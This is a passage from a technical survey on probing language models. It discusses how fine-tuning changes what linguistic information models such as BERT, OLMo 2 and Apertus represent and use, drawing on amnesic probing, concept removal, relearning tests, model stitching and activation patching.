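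The model lost the generalization that "z z" and "x y" are the same kind of phrase, and its predictions were worse without it. Such a generalization is closer to what people ordinarily mean by linguistic knowledge than the mere presence of information is. A typical before-and-after study retrains its probe on examples of every kind, so it could miss this loss entirely.

Another limitation is that the main experiments only narrowed the training data. The model was still trained to predict words, on data that covered half of the grammar. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones, the model at first predicted words using only the levels below the change, then gradually learned the new structure. But they measured its representations using the new grammar, so the results don't show how long its representations of the old grammar lasted.

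Fine-tuning BERT on QQP is a bigger change still, because it replaces word prediction with a different objective. The new objective could push the representations steadily away from encoding word order, or it could just no longer correct the damage done by noise. Either would fit Mehrafarin and colleagues' finding that the number of updates matters more than the variety of examples. Repeating the fine-tuning at several learning rates could help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy on bigram shift depends on the number of steps times the learning rate, a steady push is the better explanation. If it depends on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, noise is more likely.

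## Tests of whether the model still uses what a probe can read

In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the model's predictions got worse as its representations decayed, which suggests that the model had been using those representations. Most before-and-after probing studies include no such check. A retrained probe can stay accurate after the model stops using a property, or lose accuracy while the model still uses it.

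The square with four corners shows how a model can use information that a linear probe can't read. Suppose each corner has a different correct next word. An output layer with one linear score per word can always predict the correct one, because it compares four scores, while a linear probe draws a single boundary. The predicted word then depends on whether the sentence is intact, even though no linear probe classifies more than three corners correctly.

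### Properties that the training task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can read something the model has no use for. They trained models on parts of MNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained other models on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI examples. They then trained probes to read tense from both sets of models, and repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of subjects and objects.

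The models were older than BERT. One added up a sentence's word vectors, and the others were recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions. Each cell shows probing accuracy after ordinary training, then after training with the property held constant, where guessing would give 50 percent in either case.

| Sentence vector | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
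| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Holding the property constant lowered probing accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only by 0.8 points on average. The properties probably still varied somewhat, since the automatic labels used for the selection matched the probing benchmark's labels for only 88 to 89 percent of sentences. Still, the probes could read most of the same information whether or not it was useful for the task.

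Much of the information that probes could read came from the pre-trained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, probing accuracy on tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent for the model that adds up word vectors. Pre-training similarly gives BERT information that the new task may not require and that fine-tuning may not remove.

Even without pre-training, models also pick up information that is useless for their task. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c much better than chance, but it did worse on networks with smaller vectors. This suggests that large networks retain such details partly because they have spare capacity.

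The same design would work for fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of BERT on data in which a property varies and another on the same number of examples in which it is constant, then compare both with the original. If probing accuracy fell equally in both copies, the fall would not depend on whether the task needs the property. This would directly test the claim by Durrani and colleagues that some tasks preserve linguistic information because they depend on it.

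### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to delete it and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a model's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the component that the probe reads. For a probe with a single weight vector w, this replaces h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. A property with many labels has one weight vector per label.
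3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until the latest probe is within one point of always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much its output has changed.

Deleting any directions from a vector could harm the output, so the researchers also delete the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they append a small learned vector for the correct label to each vector that has lost the property, then retrain the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

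They applied the method to BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94 percent of the words correctly. The last three columns show its accuracy after each kind of removal.

| Property | Probing accuracy | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property removed, correct labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
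| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but removing this information does not harm BERT's word prediction. The information is therefore readable but unused at this point in the network. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may well have used it in earlier layers.

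By contrast, removing the 12-label version of part of speech lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions. In this test BERT could see the words it had to predict, so the task was mostly copying, and removing a word's part of speech also removes some of the information that identifies the word. But the result holds when the words are hidden. BERT then predicts 57.0 percent of them correctly, which falls to 33.3 percent after removing part of speech and to 54.6 percent after removing random directions.

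The 87-point drop is much weaker evidence that BERT uses dependency information than it first appears. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. When the words were hidden, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7 percent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but by their own rule, there is no evidence of use when a random control has the same effect.

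They also write that a model can't use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. The four corners show that this is not true of linear probes in general. A property may survive this kind of removal in a nonlinear form.

To compare how a model uses linguistic information before and after fine-tuning, an experimenter should find the directions to remove separately in each model. The old directions may encode something else if fine-tuning has rotated the representations. The two models must also produce the same kind of output. A base model and its chat version both predict the next word, so their losses are comparable. BERT fine-tuned on QQP no longer predicts words, so its loss can't be compared with that of pre-trained BERT. The experimenter could instead train a QQP output layer on the frozen pre-trained BERT, then remove word-order information from both models and compare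 the effects on QQP performance.

### When removal deletes the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that concept-removal methods can fail because they rely on a probe to identify the property. They prove that a probe is likely to use other features too, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing what the probe reads can therefore destroy features the model needs for its task while leaving some of the property behind.

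The two-number representation from the theory section shows how. The first number is word order, T, and the second is topic, S. Suppose that they agree in 90 percent of sentences, and that each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average of label times coordinate is 1 for the first number and 0.8 for the second, so a heavily penalized probe for word order has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8. Removing that direction turns the second number into

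(S − 0.8T) / 1.64

plus noise. In the sentences where word order and topic agree, its size shrinks from 1 to 0.12. A model that uses only the topic would now make many mistakes, and its accuracy would fall from almost 100 percent to about 76. The experimenter would conclude that the model had used word order.

Neither control would prevent this error. Removing one random direction from a 768-dimensional space barely affects performance. If the output layer receives the correct value of T, it can learn to add back the missing 0.8T and recover the topic, so performance returns even though the model never used T. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove unrelated properties even when performance returns.

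Balanced training data would fix the problem in this example. Bigram shift is fairly well suited to the method because the swaps do not depend on the sentence's topic. But a swap also makes most sentences unacceptable, so removing a probe's directions for word order would probably remove part of the model's judgment of acceptability too. If removal did more damage after fine-tuning on CoLA than before, the model might be using word order more, or word order and acceptability might have become harder to separate.

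*Beyond Decodability* (2026) avoids deletion by reversing the probe. It tries to reconstruct a model's vectors from a set of properties, rather than predict a property from the vectors, and measures how much each property contributes. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, a standard probe could still detect speech sounds in the top layers, but those sounds contributed very little to the reconstruction. The same was true of speaker identity in a model fine-tuned to transcribe speech. So a property can remain readable after fine-tuning even though it accounts for only a tiny part of the variation in the vectors. That makes it less likely that the model relies on the property, but doesn't rule it out, since a later layer can amplify a small signal.

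### Lost performance that comes back

If a model stops doing something after fine-tuning, the easiest way to test whether it still can is to change the prompt. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) suggest that models infer from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. They therefore made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data without changing the skill required. Because most of that data is in English, they could often do this by translating the prompt into another language. Translation partly restored the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had suppressed, and the reasoning ability that models had lost in fine-tuning on code.

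If a prompt recovers a skill after fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that the skill survived, because prompting does not change the weights. A failed prompt is only weak evidence that the skill was lost, since another prompt might have worked.

Brief retraining is a more powerful test, but it can teach the skill again. Zheng and colleagues solved this problem for factual knowledge by retraining the model on facts about half of the people and testing it on the other half. This does not work well for grammar, because a model can learn a rule from half of the examples and apply it to the rest.

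For grammar, then, the measure has to be how quickly the model relearns the skill. That speed can be interpreted only by comparing it with the speed of a model that never had the skill. Suppose a fine-tuned model needs 200 steps to regain 80 percent accuracy, and a comparison model needs 1,000 steps to reach it for the first time. The fine-tuned model needs 80 percent fewer steps. If the fine-tuned model also needs about 1,000 steps, nothing that speeds up learning has survived.

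The ideal comparison is a model that had the same pre-training and fine-tuning but did not learn the skill in pre-training. A network with random weights is a poor substitute because it also has to learn everything else about the language, so almost any pre-trained model would beat it. Jain and colleagues came close to the ideal with a model pre-trained on stories without plot twists. For BERT and word order, the comparison could be a second BERT, pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. Researchers would fine-tune both models on QQP and then train them on normal text. This would help to settle whether BERT lost its knowledge of word order when fine-tuning on QQP reduced probing accuracy to near chance.

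Fast relearning is better evidence than slow relearning. A model may relearn slowly only because it first has to undo a strong preference against the old rules, as in the grammar experiments.

### Where the answers changed

Prompting and retraining can show that information survived, but not why the model stopped using it. Laubrock looked for the cause by exchanging parts of base and post-trained models. He measured both probes and answers with

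d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This is the same separation that determines how much a rotation harms a probe. A d′ of 0 means guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and 2 to about 0.92. A negative d′ means that the ranking is the wrong way round. For the answers, Laubrock ranked the texts by how much more probable the model considered the answer "AI" than the answer "human".

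On this scale, post-training lowered the scores for answers about authorship by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. Some scores fell well below zero. For example, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on short chat messages, meaning it rated the human messages as the more likely to be AI-written. A bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it would shift the answers for all the texts equally.

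Laubrock then applied probes trained on each base model to its final version, and vice versa. For probes that read the vectors of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 d′ at every depth. Many of these probes were at their maximum score, where a small loss would not show up. But on the short chat messages, where the probes scored below the maximum, no model lost more than 0.16 d′.

Results were very different at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. In the upper third of the network, carried-over probes lost between 0.7 and 1.9 d′ on average. Retrained probes also got worse in four of the six families on at least one kind of text, by as much as 0.90 d′. Many studies of chat models probe only the last token. Someone who did so here could conclude that a model had lost information that was still intact a few tokens earlier.

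Laubrock used model stitching and activation patching to locate the change. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Activation patching copies vectors at chosen tokens from one model into another during a run. The table shows d′ for the answers of Apertus 1.5 8B, a 32-layer model, on summaries of textbook chapters. The fine-tuned version is the model after the first stage of post-training.

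| Model | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest from base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with base vectors for the text at layer 16 | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base vectors for the question at layer 16 | 0.41 |
| Base, with fine-tuned vectors for the text at layer 16 | 0.43 |
| Base, with fine-tuned vectors for the question at layer 16 | −0.42 |

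Swapping the text's vectors at the middle of the network made almost no difference, but swapping the vectors of the question that followed the text changed the answers completely. So the text's vectors in the fine-tuned model still contained the information it needed, but the model used that information differently when processing the question. The stitching results are also evidence that fine-tuning changes more than the final layers, since the first eight layers were enough to restore or destroy the base model's performance.

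However, the hybrid with the −0.50 result did much worse than either model it came from, so stitching can have effects of its own. Stitching shows which weights can produce the difference, but not where in the network it normally arises.

### Where the representation changed too

The same methods also found changes in what the models represent. In the lower layers of Apertus, swapping the text's vectors transferred between about a fifth and two thirds of the change in authorship answers. The clearest case is OLMo 2 7B. The base model was poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," and fine-tuning greatly improved its answers. Laubrock copied only the statement's vectors at layer 12 from the fine-tuned model into the base model. This transferred 82 percent of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use these vectors correctly. In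 the three other models he tested, the highest share ranged from 19 to 45 percent.

Probing accuracy did not show this. Probes at the last token distinguished true from false negated statements perfectly in OLMo 2, both before and after fine-tuning. Laubrock did find a change with a different probe, trained on simple statements without "not" and applied to the negated ones. In base OLMo 2 its d′ was −1.28, so the direction it had learned apparently reflected whether a city and a country belong together rather than whether the sentence was true. After fine-tuning, d′ was 0.69, and in Apertus it rose from −1.43 to 3.05. As in the grammar experiments, a probe that had to generalize to new cases detected a change that an ordinary retrained probe missed.

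Laubrock also tested whether training can create a new readout. He fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a news article was written by a human or an AI. On new articles, d′ was 4.28 with the judgments and −0.30 without them. Probes at the text transferred almost without loss in both cases. On chat messages, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58. The model's answers on these messages correlated with the scores of a news probe fitted to the base model (rank correlation 0.68), even though that probe ranks chat messages the wrong way round. So the model had learned to use a signal it already represented, but it also used that signal on chat messages, where it did not apply.

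These tasks don't test grammar, and the models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters. But the results give a concrete explanation of how a model's answers can change while probing accuracy doesn't, as He and colleagues found for grammar.

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, found a similar division when they changed the prompt rather than the weights. They probed every layer for the information needed in five yes-or-no judgment tasks. While the model was processing its input, this information varied little between prompts and was only weakly related to the model's behaviour. While the model was producing its response, the information varied much more and correlated strongly with behaviour. The correlation doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but it suggests that probes on the response predict behaviour better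 than probes on the input, which better reflect the information available to the model.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

The most relevant causal evidence on grammar itself comes from Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They looked for the attention heads that help a model choose the right verb ending, as in "hablo" after the Spanish "yo" (I) and "hablas" after "tú" (you). They ran a model on a prompt with one pronoun, copied in the output of a single head from a run with the other pronoun, and measured how far this restored the preference for the other ending. They repeated this for every head to map which ones affect the choice. Within the same model, the maps for different languages with such endings had an average correlation of 0.59.

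The researchers then compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The similarity between languages changed only modestly and in no consistent direction, so they conclude that instruction tuning does not substantially reorganize this structure.

That is plausible, but the comparison does not quite establish it. Gidi and colleagues compared languages within each model, not the heads of a base model with those of its tuned version. If tuning caused different heads to handle agreement in every language at once, the similarity between languages could stay the same. Correlating the base and tuned models' maps for one language would be a better test, and it would be fairly simple because the tuned model has the same architecture as the base model it came from. The study also used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether tuning caused new errors.

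### Does unused knowledge count as knowledge?

One could object that information a model never uses should not be called knowledge. On this view, fine-tuning that leaves a property readable but unused has destroyed the knowledge, and a gain in probing accuracy that never affects the output is not learning. For example, a probe can detect the random letter c, but it would be strange to say the network has knowledge of where the letter occurs, since the network never uses it.

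The objection is weaker when "never" only means "not in this task". People still know a language while they are speaking another one. Zheng and colleagues' model recovered the facts it had been taught, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had destroyed them. Laubrock describes the information in such cases as available but not accessible, a distinction borrowed from memory research.

A reasonable compromise is to count information as knowledge if the model uses it under some realistic prompt, or after training that could not have taught it. This definition excludes the letter c and includes the recovered facts. It also makes loss harder to prove, because researchers have to try more than one prompt or task.

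BERT fine-tuned on QQP remains a borderline case. It can only judge whether two questions mean the same thing, whatever the prompt, and it hardly needs word order to do so. As long as the model keeps its new output layer, it may well never use any word-order information left in its vectors. But an engineer can replace that layer in minutes and train the network for another task, and Ravichander and colleagues consider probes useful for showing what information such a task could use.
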